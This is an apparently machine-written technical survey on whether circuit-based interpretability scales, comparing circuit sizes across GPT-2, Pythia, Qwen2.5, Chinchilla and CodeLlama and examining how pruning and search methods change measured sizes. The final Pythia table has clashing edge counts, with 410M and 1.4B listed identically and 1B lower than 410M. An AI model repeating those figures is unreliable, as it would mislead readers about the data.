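# Estimating the effort of interpreting frontier AI models from trends in circuit size

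## What a circuit is and what the estimate requires

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does from the computation inside it. Researchers often study one behaviour at a time, looking for the part of the network responsible, called a circuit, and trying to explain how it works. Most of the circuits that researchers have explained in detail come from small models. Whether the approach can work on the far larger models that companies now sell depends on how quickly circuits grow with the model and how much human and machine labour each one takes.

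### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of one. Its parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it computes these probabilities from the text. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still experiment on, has a little over 100 million parameters.

The model computes in a stack of layers. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies information from the ones with the most weight. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works within a single position, passing the list through a set of simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with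 twelve heads and one MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and unlike the parameters, they change with the input text.

The model can be treated as a graph in which each node is a component, such as a head or an MLP block, and each edge is the path by which one component's output reaches another. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small (the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output) and roughly 32,000 edges. There are so many edges because each component can read the output of every earlier one, and each head reads through three separate channels. A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces most of the model's performance on one task or prompt.

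### The indirect object circuit

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

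The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced the signal along one path with its value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the correct name's lead over the other name fell. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Three duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads provide much the same signal by another route. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, mostly as the position of the first "John" and less as the name itself. This turns the three name mover heads away from "John", and they copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name mover heads work against the correct answer; Wang and colleagues speculated that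 these reduce the model's loss when it is wrong. The last eight are backup name movers, which contribute little until someone disables the regular ones. When the researchers did so, the lead fell by only 5%.

So even the circuit for a task this simple has backup components and components that make the model worse at the task. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks unexplained, though disabling all of them after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

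A circuit's size means little unless we know what the researchers counted as a node. The 26-head circuit contains 18% of the model's 144 heads but 1.1% of its pairs of head and token position, which is the figure Wang and colleagues give. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that existing automated methods ignore position.

### Testing a circuit

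Ablation, the basic experiment, means switching off or replacing a component's output and seeing what changes. The crude version sets the output to zero, which gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the output's usual average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which person is which and keeps the rest.

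A faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) run the model on the normal sentence but overwrite every edge outside the circuit with its value from a corrupted one. Here the corrupted sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". If the output is still "Mary", the circuit is faithful. Circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges, so the test corrupts nearly the whole network. Faithfulness is usually measured by how much of the behaviour remains. Tigges and colleagues required 80% of the full model's performance, and the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit kept 87%.

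Faithfulness alone does not settle which heads belong in the circuit. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. By their list it has 13 heads, and it matched the full model's lead at least as closely. To justify including the other half of the heads, they needed a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires that disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model have the same effect on both. The larger circuit did better on most versions of this test, but a targeted search still found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original lead.

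### Features, replacement models and attribution graphs

Heads and neurons are convenient units, but not very good ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, and that heads have the same problem. Much recent work therefore uses features, which are directions in the model's activations that often match concepts a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words. Researchers find features by training a dictionary, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a very large vocabulary, using only a few entries at a time. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

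A replacement model is a copy of the original in which such features replace the MLP blocks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built theirs with a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features each read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The copy is only a rough match. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, which were limited to prompts the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers add error nodes that make up the difference, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the method doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, which is sometimes the entire explanation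 for the output. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added a way of explaining attention patterns.

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on the California ones, the output became Sacramento.

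Even a short prompt can yield an attribution graph with millions of edges, which is too many to read, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that contribute least. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically cuts the nodes about tenfold and the edges about five-hundredfold, and loses around 20% of the behaviour explained. One graph, for a made-up acronym, was pruned to 55 nodes, but others keep hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. An attribution graph is also much narrower in scope than the indirect object circuit, since it explains one output token on one prompt, while Wang and colleagues explained a whole family of sentences.

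### What counts as interpreting

Claims about automated interpretability are easy to misread because "interpreting" a behaviour can mean finding the subgraph, describing what its parts do, or checking that the explanation is right. This division follows Sharkey and colleagues' split of reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation.

Finding the circuit is the most automated part of the work. The usual starting point is *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works back from the output and deletes each edge whose removal barely changes the result. ACDC recovered most of the known circuits but tended to miss some kinds of component, including the negative name movers. Khadka goes further with a learned procedure that transfers to behaviours outside its training, but states that it automates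 only the search.

Description has stayed closer to manual work. To support the label "name mover", Wang and colleagues separately tested whether the heads copy names in general. The three name movers had the input name among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. This test covered only one of the circuit's seven groups of heads. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written feature labels but generally found human ones more reliable, and they found no automatic way of grouping related features that was good enough for their purposes. Human labels can be wrong too. Even for two-digit addition, where a researcher can plot a feature's response to every possible problem, the team found that it had mislabelled many features from text examples alone.

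Checking a proposed circuit means using it to predict something new. The indirect object circuit depends on spotting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues wrote sentences in which both names repeat. On these sentences, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Although five people worked on this one small task, they list checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads that they skipped for lack of time.

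### The bookkeeping

No published work appears to derive total effort from circuit size. The formulas below only organize that calculation, and no source has tested them as a whole.

Researcher hours = N × s × t / p

Computing = R + N × c

s = a × P^b

| Term | Meaning | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| N | Prompts or behaviours to explain | A guess, which depends on the purpose |
| s | Circuit size, in nodes | Measurements in small models and on selected prompts in larger ones |
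| t | Hours to describe and check one node | A guess, from rough impressions of the time a whole graph takes |
| p | Share of attempts that yield an explanation | One informal figure, about a quarter, from Lindsey and colleagues |
| R | Cost of training the replacement model | Estimates by Ameisen and colleagues for open models of 2 and 9 billion parameters |
| c | Cost of finding and labelling one circuit, failed attempts included | Partly calculable; labelling depends on who or what does it |
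| P | Number of parameters | Public for open models, undisclosed for most leading commercial ones |
| a, b | How circuit size scales with P | Not fitted by Tigges and colleagues, who report only correlations |

This example of the first line uses invented inputs of 100 prompts, 55 nodes per prompt, three minutes per node and a success rate p of one in four. The successful explanations take 275 hours, and dividing by p gives a total of 1,100 hours.

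Dividing by p is the most questionable step. It assumes that a failure takes as much effort as a success, whereas a researcher may recognise a hopeless graph quickly. If a failure takes a tenth as much effort, the multiplier drops from 4 to 1.3, since there are three failures for every success. Dividing by p can also underestimate the effort, because it assumes that a researcher who fails on one prompt can move to another that will do just as well. Someone who needs to explain a particular behaviour can't do so by trying more prompts if the crucial step lies in attention patterns or among the error nodes. In that case, p limits what the method can explain at all. The value of p is also uncertain, since Lindsey and colleagues say the rate is difficult to quantify, and it describes the prompts they happened to try.

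Multiplying s by t assumes that a graph twice as large takes twice as long to interpret. The time could grow faster than s if a researcher has to follow the connections, because edges usually far outnumber nodes. It could grow more slowly if researchers group similar features, as Anthropic's researchers do by hand, because a group of twenty needs only one explanation.

The third line matters most for very large models. If b is 0, circuits stay the same size as models grow. If b is 0.5, a model with 100 times the parameters has circuits 10 times larger, and if b is 1, they are 100 times larger. Researcher hours rise in the same proportion if nothing else changes. Tigges and colleagues found that node counts rise with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. These correlations show how consistent the trend is, but not how steep it is, which is what b measures.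 Their nodes are also attention heads and MLP blocks, and a model has a limited number of these. A graph built from a dictionary of 30 million features has no comparable limit, so an exponent fitted to one kind of circuit may not hold for the other.

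## Measured circuit sizes in small and large models

To estimate how fast circuits grow with model size, researchers need circuits for the same task in models that differ in size and little else. Tigges and colleagues found such circuits in Pythia, a family of open models that share an architecture and a training dataset. Other researchers have measured circuits in much larger models, but each study covered one model and used a different method.

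### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues measured circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks was finding the indirect object. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 32. For subject-verb agreement, it should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". For gendered pronouns, it should complete "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". By the end of training, all but the smallest model do these tasks about equally well, so better performance can't explain a bigger circuit among them.

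They found circuits using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). EAP-IG replaces the direct test of an edge, which is to corrupt it, run the model again and see how much worse it does. Testing every edge in GPT-2 small this way takes 32,491 runs, and the direct test is too slow for large models because they have more edges and each run takes longer.

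EAP-IG estimates all these effects from a handful of runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean sentence and the corrupted one and records every component's output. For the edge from component u to component v, the difference between u's two outputs is the change that corrupting the edge would make to v's input. The researcher then computes how fast the loss (a measure of how badly the model does the task) changes as v's input changes. This rate is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input, and multiplying it by the difference gives an estimate of the damage from corrupting the edge. One backward pass produces the gradients for every component.

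Up to this point the method is ordinary edge attribution patching, which has a known flaw. A gradient describes only small changes, so if the loss happens to be flat around the clean sentence, an important edge gets a score near zero. EAP-IG instead averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean sentences:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)) / ∂xᵥ, summed over k = 1 to m

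Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted sentences, xᵥ is v's input, L is the loss, and e and e′ are the lists of numbers that represent the two sentences' tokens when they enter the model. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends (m = 5) were enough.

Tigges and colleagues built circuits from the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, so the circuits could include components that work against the right answer. They used a binary search to find the smallest circuit that kept 80% of the full model's performance, starting with a range of one edge to 5% of the model's edges. They repeated this at 154 checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

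"Smallest" here means the smallest that the procedure can find. Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, scoring edges by their effect on the correct name's lead. Its circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from exact tests of each edge quickly passed 80%. EAP-IG also did worse on a gender-bias task, but by a smaller margin and only for circuits of up to 500 edges. On the other four tasks, the exact tests had no clear advantage. The Pythia sizes are therefore upper bounds on the size of the smallest faithful circuit, and the bounds may be looser for some tasks than for others.

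### How much the correlations show

Node counts rose with model size on all four tasks. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both the indirect object task and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns, each calculated from six models. By a standard significance test, if circuit size were unrelated to model size, six independent points would still show a correlation at least as strong as 0.6 about one time in five, 0.72 about one time in nine, and 0.9 about one time in seventy. So only the greater-than result is strong evidence of a trend by itself, although the fact that all four correlations are positive is some further evidence.

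The slope is unknown because the correlation does not determine it. The correlation would be 1 whether circuits grew in a straight line from 100 to 110 nodes across the six models or from 100 to 1,000.

The averages are also problematic because each model's figure is its mean node count over all checkpoints, including the early ones at which it could not yet do the task. Tigges and colleagues caution that circuits from such checkpoints generally mean little. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the indirect object task, and it has the smallest circuit on that task. It is still one of the six points, and because it is at the low end of the size range, its small circuit strengthens the trend.

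The 5% cap may also affect the measured sizes. If a task needed more than 5% of the edges, the search would miss the circuit, and Tigges and colleagues describe no rule for such cases. The cap also allows more edges in larger models, from about 1,600 in Pythia-160M to about 11,600 in Pythia-1.4B, calculated from the models' layer and head counts. If some circuits ended up at the cap, their measured size would rise with the model regardless of their true size.

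Pythia also includes models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues tested how well these models do the tasks but left them out of the circuit search because of the computation it required. Their measurements of circuit size therefore stop at the model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is 40 times the size of the smallest.

### More heads in the same roles

The extra nodes in larger models seem mostly to repeat roles that smaller models already have. Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect object circuit in Pythia-160M by hand, much as Wang and colleagues had done for GPT-2 small, and then checked whether the same steps explain the larger models. For each step, they measured what share of the effect came from heads of the expected type, such as how much of the influence on the name movers came from S-inhibition heads. The shares were generally above 50% in every model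 from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

They conclude that as models grow, more heads take on each role, and heads do not necessarily become more specialised. A tenth name mover should take much less time to explain than the first, so if circuits grow mainly by adding such repeats, researcher time would grow more slowly than circuit size.

Labels for attention heads don't always apply across models, though. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the circuits in the larger models do. Pythia-160M also has copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared. These help the model by reducing the wrong name's score, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small reduce the right name's score. A researcher who reused the GPT-2 labels would wrongly expect the Pythia heads to hurt performance.

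Roles can also move between heads during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task. The number of nodes in a circuit sometimes held steady over training and sometimes fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern by model or task. Circuit size measured at the end of training can therefore differ from the size earlier in training, although the set of nodes in the circuit changed less in the larger models.

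### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how concentrated a circuit is depends much more on the design of the attention heads than on the number of parameters. Each head compares a query from its current position with a key from each earlier position to choose which tokens to copy from, and the information it copies is called a value. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped query attention, which saves memory, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, uses the grouped version, and Venkatesh believes that most leading commercial models use this or something similar.

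Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. For each task, Venkatesh ranked a model's attention heads by importance and removed them one after another until performance had fallen by 80%. The tasks were finding the indirect object of a sentence, induction (predicting B after A when "A B" appeared earlier in a random sequence) and recalling facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh tested factual recall on two sets of questions, one with the facts that the particular model knew and the other with only those that all three models in its family knew.

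| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts its whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the induction task, so its entry for that task is meaningless. Venkatesh's figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts conflict, since the text gives both one and eight removals.

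The differences between the families are large, but the table does not measure circuit size as Tigges and colleagues did. They counted the nodes that are enough to do a task, while Venkatesh counted the removals that are enough to break it. If ten heads work in a chain, each passing its result to the next, removing any one breaks the chain, so Venkatesh's count is 1, although a researcher would have to explain all ten heads to explain the behaviour. A circuit with many backups has a high count, so the number depends heavily on the model's redundancy.

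A removal is also a different unit in each family. Disabling one set of keys and values in a Qwen2.5 model disables every query head that uses it, which by Venkatesh's head counts is six heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. The five most important heads for the indirect object task in each Qwen2.5 model all come from a single group, so successive removals may affect the same group. Six removals could therefore disable 6 to 36 query heads in the 1.5B model and 7 to 42 in the 7B model. The induction counts for the Pythia models of similar size, 22 and 28, fall within those ranges. Part of the gap between the families, and perhaps all of it on induction, may come from this difference in units.

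The factual recall results have a different weakness. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head is in layer 0 for both facts and indirect objects. Every later layer builds on the output of this first layer, so removing a head there might impair the model on any text, in which case the result wouldn't locate the circuit for a task. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer and found no harm. This shows that not every removal breaks the model, but removing a head from layer 0 could still cause general damage. A better control would be to remove the same layer 0 head and measure how well the model predicts unrelated text, but Venkatesh reports no such test.

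Venkatesh's method of removing heads adds to this worry because it set their values to zero, a crude form of ablation. Hanna and colleagues note that zeroing a component can break a model even when the component is unimportant. Venkatesh also found that the same Qwen2.5 heads mattered for easy and hard facts, and took this as a sign of a stable circuit that would suit safety monitoring. But general damage would produce the same pattern, since a head that the whole model depends on would matter for every question.

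The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Venkatesh tested the Pythia models on 84 facts common to them and the Qwen2.5 models on 230, and phrased the prompts as sentences to complete for one family and as questions for the other. Prompts can greatly affect the result. Pythia-6.9B lost its ability to recall facts after 4 removals on one set of facts and after 93 on the other, easier set. Isolating the effect of grouped query attention would take two models trained identically except for the attention design.

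The claim that attention design, rather than scale, determines circuit size is therefore unproven. The results are evidence against a simple rule that larger models always have more spread-out circuits. Within Pythia, the count for induction rose only from 22 to 28 while the number of parameters grew fivefold, and the counts for indirect objects and shared facts fell and then rose.

### Chinchilla and CodeLlama

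Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, may be the largest model for which researchers at a major laboratory have published a detailed circuit analysis using the older, head-based methods. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They examined how the model picks the letter A, B, C or D once it has determined which answer is right, but not how it determines that. They could not trace this circuit through smaller versions of the model, because those could not do the task. On a standard set of exam questions, the 70B model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7B model did so 26% of the time, which is about chance.

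Chinchilla's final scores are, apart from a scaling factor, a sum of contributions from every head and MLP block. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore compute from a single run how much each component directly raised the right letter's score relative to the other three. They averaged this over 128 questions and ranked the components. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, so these 45 are less than 1% of its components. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a different question, the model mostly gave that question's answer.

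But those 45 nodes are only the last stage of the circuit. Other components determine the right answer and pass it on, and Lieberum and colleagues identified only some of them. They found a few heads that collect information from the text of the correct answer, and a diffuse set of MLP blocks that differed from one output head to another. They left out components that lower the right letter's score. The full circuit must therefore be larger than 45 nodes, by an unknown amount.

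Finding the nodes was much easier than working out what they compute, even for the output heads. The most important kind of output head attends to the letter of the correct answer and copies it. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads look for something like "the second item in a list", and showed that three dimensions were enough to capture how the heads choose a letter. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this simplified account recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have. When the labels were numbers, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla did poorly on that version anyway.

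The best-known example of a circuit that runs from input to output in a model above 10 billion parameters comes from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024). The method gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the edge's normal signal and 0 replaces it with the signal from a corrupted example. Training adjusts all these numbers together, pushing as many as possible to 0 while keeping the output close to the full model's. The method can therefore account for interactions between edges, which EAP-IG does not do because it scores edges separately.

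"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" applied its method to Meta's 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama-13B as the model evaluated expressions such as "(not False) and False". The paper found one circuit for prompts that gave instructions and another for prompts that gave three worked examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy, instructions | Accuracy, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
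| Circuit for instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit for worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The first CodeLlama circuit contains 0.03% of the model's edges and the second 0.04%. These percentages make the circuits look simpler than they are. In GPT-2 small, the same method found an indirect object circuit with 1.2% of the edges, which works out to about 390. The fraction is at least 30 times smaller in CodeLlama, but the circuits contain about three to four times as many edges. The fraction falls mainly because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and CodeLlama has 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 small. A researcher has to explain the edges that remain, so their number is a better guide to effort than the fraction.

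Accuracy on true-or-false questions is also a lenient test, since guessing gets half of them right. The circuit for instructions gave the same answer as the full model 90% of the time, so the two did not always make the same errors. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of one circuit by hand and left a full explanation to later work. They note that even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges and remain hard to interpret.

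### Which measurements can be compared

| Model | Parameters | Unit counted | Criterion | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | Heads | Found by hand; keeps 87% of the correct name's lead | 26 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | Edges | As faithful as a larger circuit found by ACDC | About 390 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Pythia, six models | 70 million to 2.8 billion | Heads and MLP blocks | Smallest circuit found that keeps 80% of performance | Rises with model size (r = 0.6 to 0.9) | Tigges and colleagues |
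| Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B | 1.4 and 6.9 billion | Heads removed | 80% damage to induction | 22 and 28 | Venkatesh |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | 1.5 and 7 billion | Removals, each disabling six or seven heads | 80% damage to induction | 6 and 6 | Venkatesh |
| CodeLlama-13B | 13 billion | Edges | Accuracy within 3 points of the full model | 1,041 and 1,464 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | Heads and MLP blocks in the last stage | 80% of the direct positive effect on the answer | 45 | Lieberum and colleagues |

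Comparisons within a single row are the most informative about scale, because the task, the unit and the model family stay the same. The best of these is the Pythia row from Tigges and colleagues. Each of Venkatesh's two rows shows how redundancy changes with size within a family, but a comparison between the two rows also reflects differences in unit and training.

The two rows from Bhaskar and colleagues come closest to a comparison between a small model and a large one, because they share a method and a unit. However, they use different tasks and criteria, and circuit size depends partly on how strongly the researchers chose to push the method towards fewer edges. The number of edges rises from 390 to between 1,000 and 1,500 over a hundredfold increase in parameters, which suggests slow growth, but two measurements on different tasks can't establish it.

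GPT-2 small's 26 heads can't be compared directly with the 45 nodes found in Chinchilla, a model 600 times larger, because the 26 heads are a whole circuit and the 45 nodes are only the end of one. The part of the GPT-2 circuit that matches Chinchilla's 32 output heads is the three name movers and, at most, the eight backups. Chinchilla therefore has roughly 3 to 11 times as many heads at this stage, but the two circuits perform different tasks, and the earlier stages of Chinchilla's circuit are still uncounted.

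## How the measuring method changes the measured size

For the same model and behaviour, the reported size of a circuit can differ by a factor of ten or more between methods. The count depends on when researchers stop deleting parts, how they search for parts to keep, and how they score what is left. Some of these effects grow with model size, so they can distort the trend as well as the individual measurements.

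### Where to stop pruning

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the attribution graph for one prompt at four settings. The prompt was the made-up acronym with the 55-node graph, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should complete with "SG".

Their pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output. It ignores the sign of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Each edge then gives the share of a node's input that comes from one source. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path, and a node's influence is the combined strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of shares and I is the identity matrix, the sum over paths of every length is

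B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, called the pruning threshold (0.8 by default). A second pass then removes weak edges between the remaining nodes.

The researchers measure how much a graph still explains with a score called completeness, which differs from the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to the indirect object circuit. The score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from tokens and features in the graph, with influential nodes counting for more. The rest of the input comes from error nodes or from pruned nodes, which count as errors.

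| Pruning threshold | Completeness | Nodes | Extra nodes per point of completeness gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 | |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 | 25 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, where a point is 0.01 of completeness. The largest graph has almost nine times as many nodes as the smallest, and each further point of completeness requires more nodes than the one before. These numbers give no reason to treat any one of the four graphs as the true circuit.

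Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while leaving a graph that a person could read. The figure of 55 nodes therefore partly depends on how large a graph people are willing to read. If researchers tuned the threshold in the same way for a much larger model, they might again get about 55 nodes, and the extra complexity would show up as lower completeness instead of a bigger graph.

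Keeping the threshold at 0.8 doesn't solve this, because the same threshold gives different completeness on different prompts. The default graph has a completeness of 0.80 for "Examiner interviews are available via telephone" and 0.70 for the acronym prompt.

### Searching harder for a smaller circuit

The search method can matter even more than the stopping point. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) search the original model, rather than a replacement model, for the heads and MLP blocks behind its answer to a single question. Many of their questions come from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions.

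They first applied EAP-IG, which Tigges and colleagues used for their Pythia measurements, to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model with 386,713 edges. On astronomy questions, the circuits EAP-IG found did better than randomly chosen edges only once they included about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model. Either the answers depend on a large part of the model, or EAP-IG is bad at finding the edges that matter.

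Wu and Barez suspected the method was at fault because a circuit built from a question sometimes failed on that question while a circuit built from a paraphrase succeeded. They attribute this to noisy gradients and to EAP-IG ignoring interactions between edges. Averaging over many examples of a task lowers the scores of edges that score highly only occasionally, but this isn't possible with a single question.

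Their remedy, best-of-N sampling, uses the noise. GPT-4o writes nine paraphrases of the question, and EAP-IG scores every edge separately on the original and on each paraphrase. This yields ten circuits for a given number of edges. The researchers run all ten on the original question and keep the most faithful one.

They also needed a new measure of faithfulness. The usual score takes the circuit's performance minus the model's performance on a corrupted question, and divides by the same difference for the full model. For ordinary questions the divisor can be close to zero or even negative. In one example, the right option trailed the average wrong option by 0.04 in probability in the full model and by 0.16 on the corrupted question, while a 5,000-edge circuit put it ahead by 0.10. The usual score is 2.15, as if the circuit recovered 215% of the performance. Their alternative, normalized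 deviation faithfulness (NDF), is

NDF = 1 − min( |L(M, q) − L(C, q)| / |L(M, q) − L(M, q′)|, 1 )

Here L is the right option's lead, M is the model, C is the circuit, q is the question and q′ is the corrupted question, which keeps the options but replaces the question's text with "Which is the most possible answer?" A circuit's NDF is 1 if it matches the model exactly and 0 if it misses by at least as much as the corruption shifts the model. The circuit in the example misses by 0.14 and the corruption shifts the model by 0.12, so its NDF is 0.

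In the 1-billion-parameter model, best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total) reached an average NDF of 0.6 on the exam questions. EAP-IG alone needed about 200,000 edges for the same score. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 1,592,881 edges, best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges (0.3%) reached 0.4, while EAP-IG fell short of that with 300,000. So for the same questions and score, the measured size differs between the two methods by about 40-fold in the smaller model and at least 60-fold in the larger one.

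An NDF of 0.4 is a lenient standard. On average, the circuit's lead is off by 60% of the shift that corruption causes, and random circuits in the smaller model already score between 0.1 and 0.2. Luck also raises the score somewhat, because the best of ten circuits is picked using the same question on which it is scored. Wu and Barez checked this by taking the best of ten random circuits, which stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so luck can't explain the result at 5,000 edges.

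A circuit may match one number on one question without computing it as the model does, and this is harder to rule out. Wu and Barez provide evidence on this from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They compared seven circuits of 500 edges, one built from an average over 1,000 sentences and six from a single sentence and its variants. All seven shared 66 edges, which suggests a common mechanism, but most of each circuit lies outside it.

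The 5,000 edges are also not a minimum. Adding paraphrases can never lower the best score, so the smallest circuit found that meets a given standard can only shrink as researchers search more, although the gains diminish. Wu and Barez chose the 5,000-edge budget in advance, so its use for both models doesn't show that circuit size stayed constant. The same number of edges recovered less in the larger model, which suggests that it needs more edges for an equal score.

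### The same search in five Pythia models

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, provide data closer to a size series. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Each prompt has five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single band of frequency in the training text. A fifth condition mixes the bands in their natural proportions. For every model and condition, they searched for a circuit three times with fresh words, which produced 75 circuits. They then extracted another 75 for subject-verb agreement.

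They used ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so changes the model's predicted probabilities by less than a set threshold. Deleting a circuit's edges from the full model left the model with at most 0.44% accuracy on the copying task, so the circuits contain something the model needs.

| Model | Edges in the model | Copying: fraction kept | Copying: edges kept | Agreement: edges kept | EAP-IG edges relative to ACDC, copying |
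|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 409 | 30 | 1.5× |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 99 | 2× |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,546 | 133 | 3× |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 911 | 151 | 3× |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,256 | 386 | 5× |

The edge counts for copying are calculated here as the average fraction times the number of edges in the model. They agree with the range of 400 to 3,600 edges per circuit that Makou and colleagues report.

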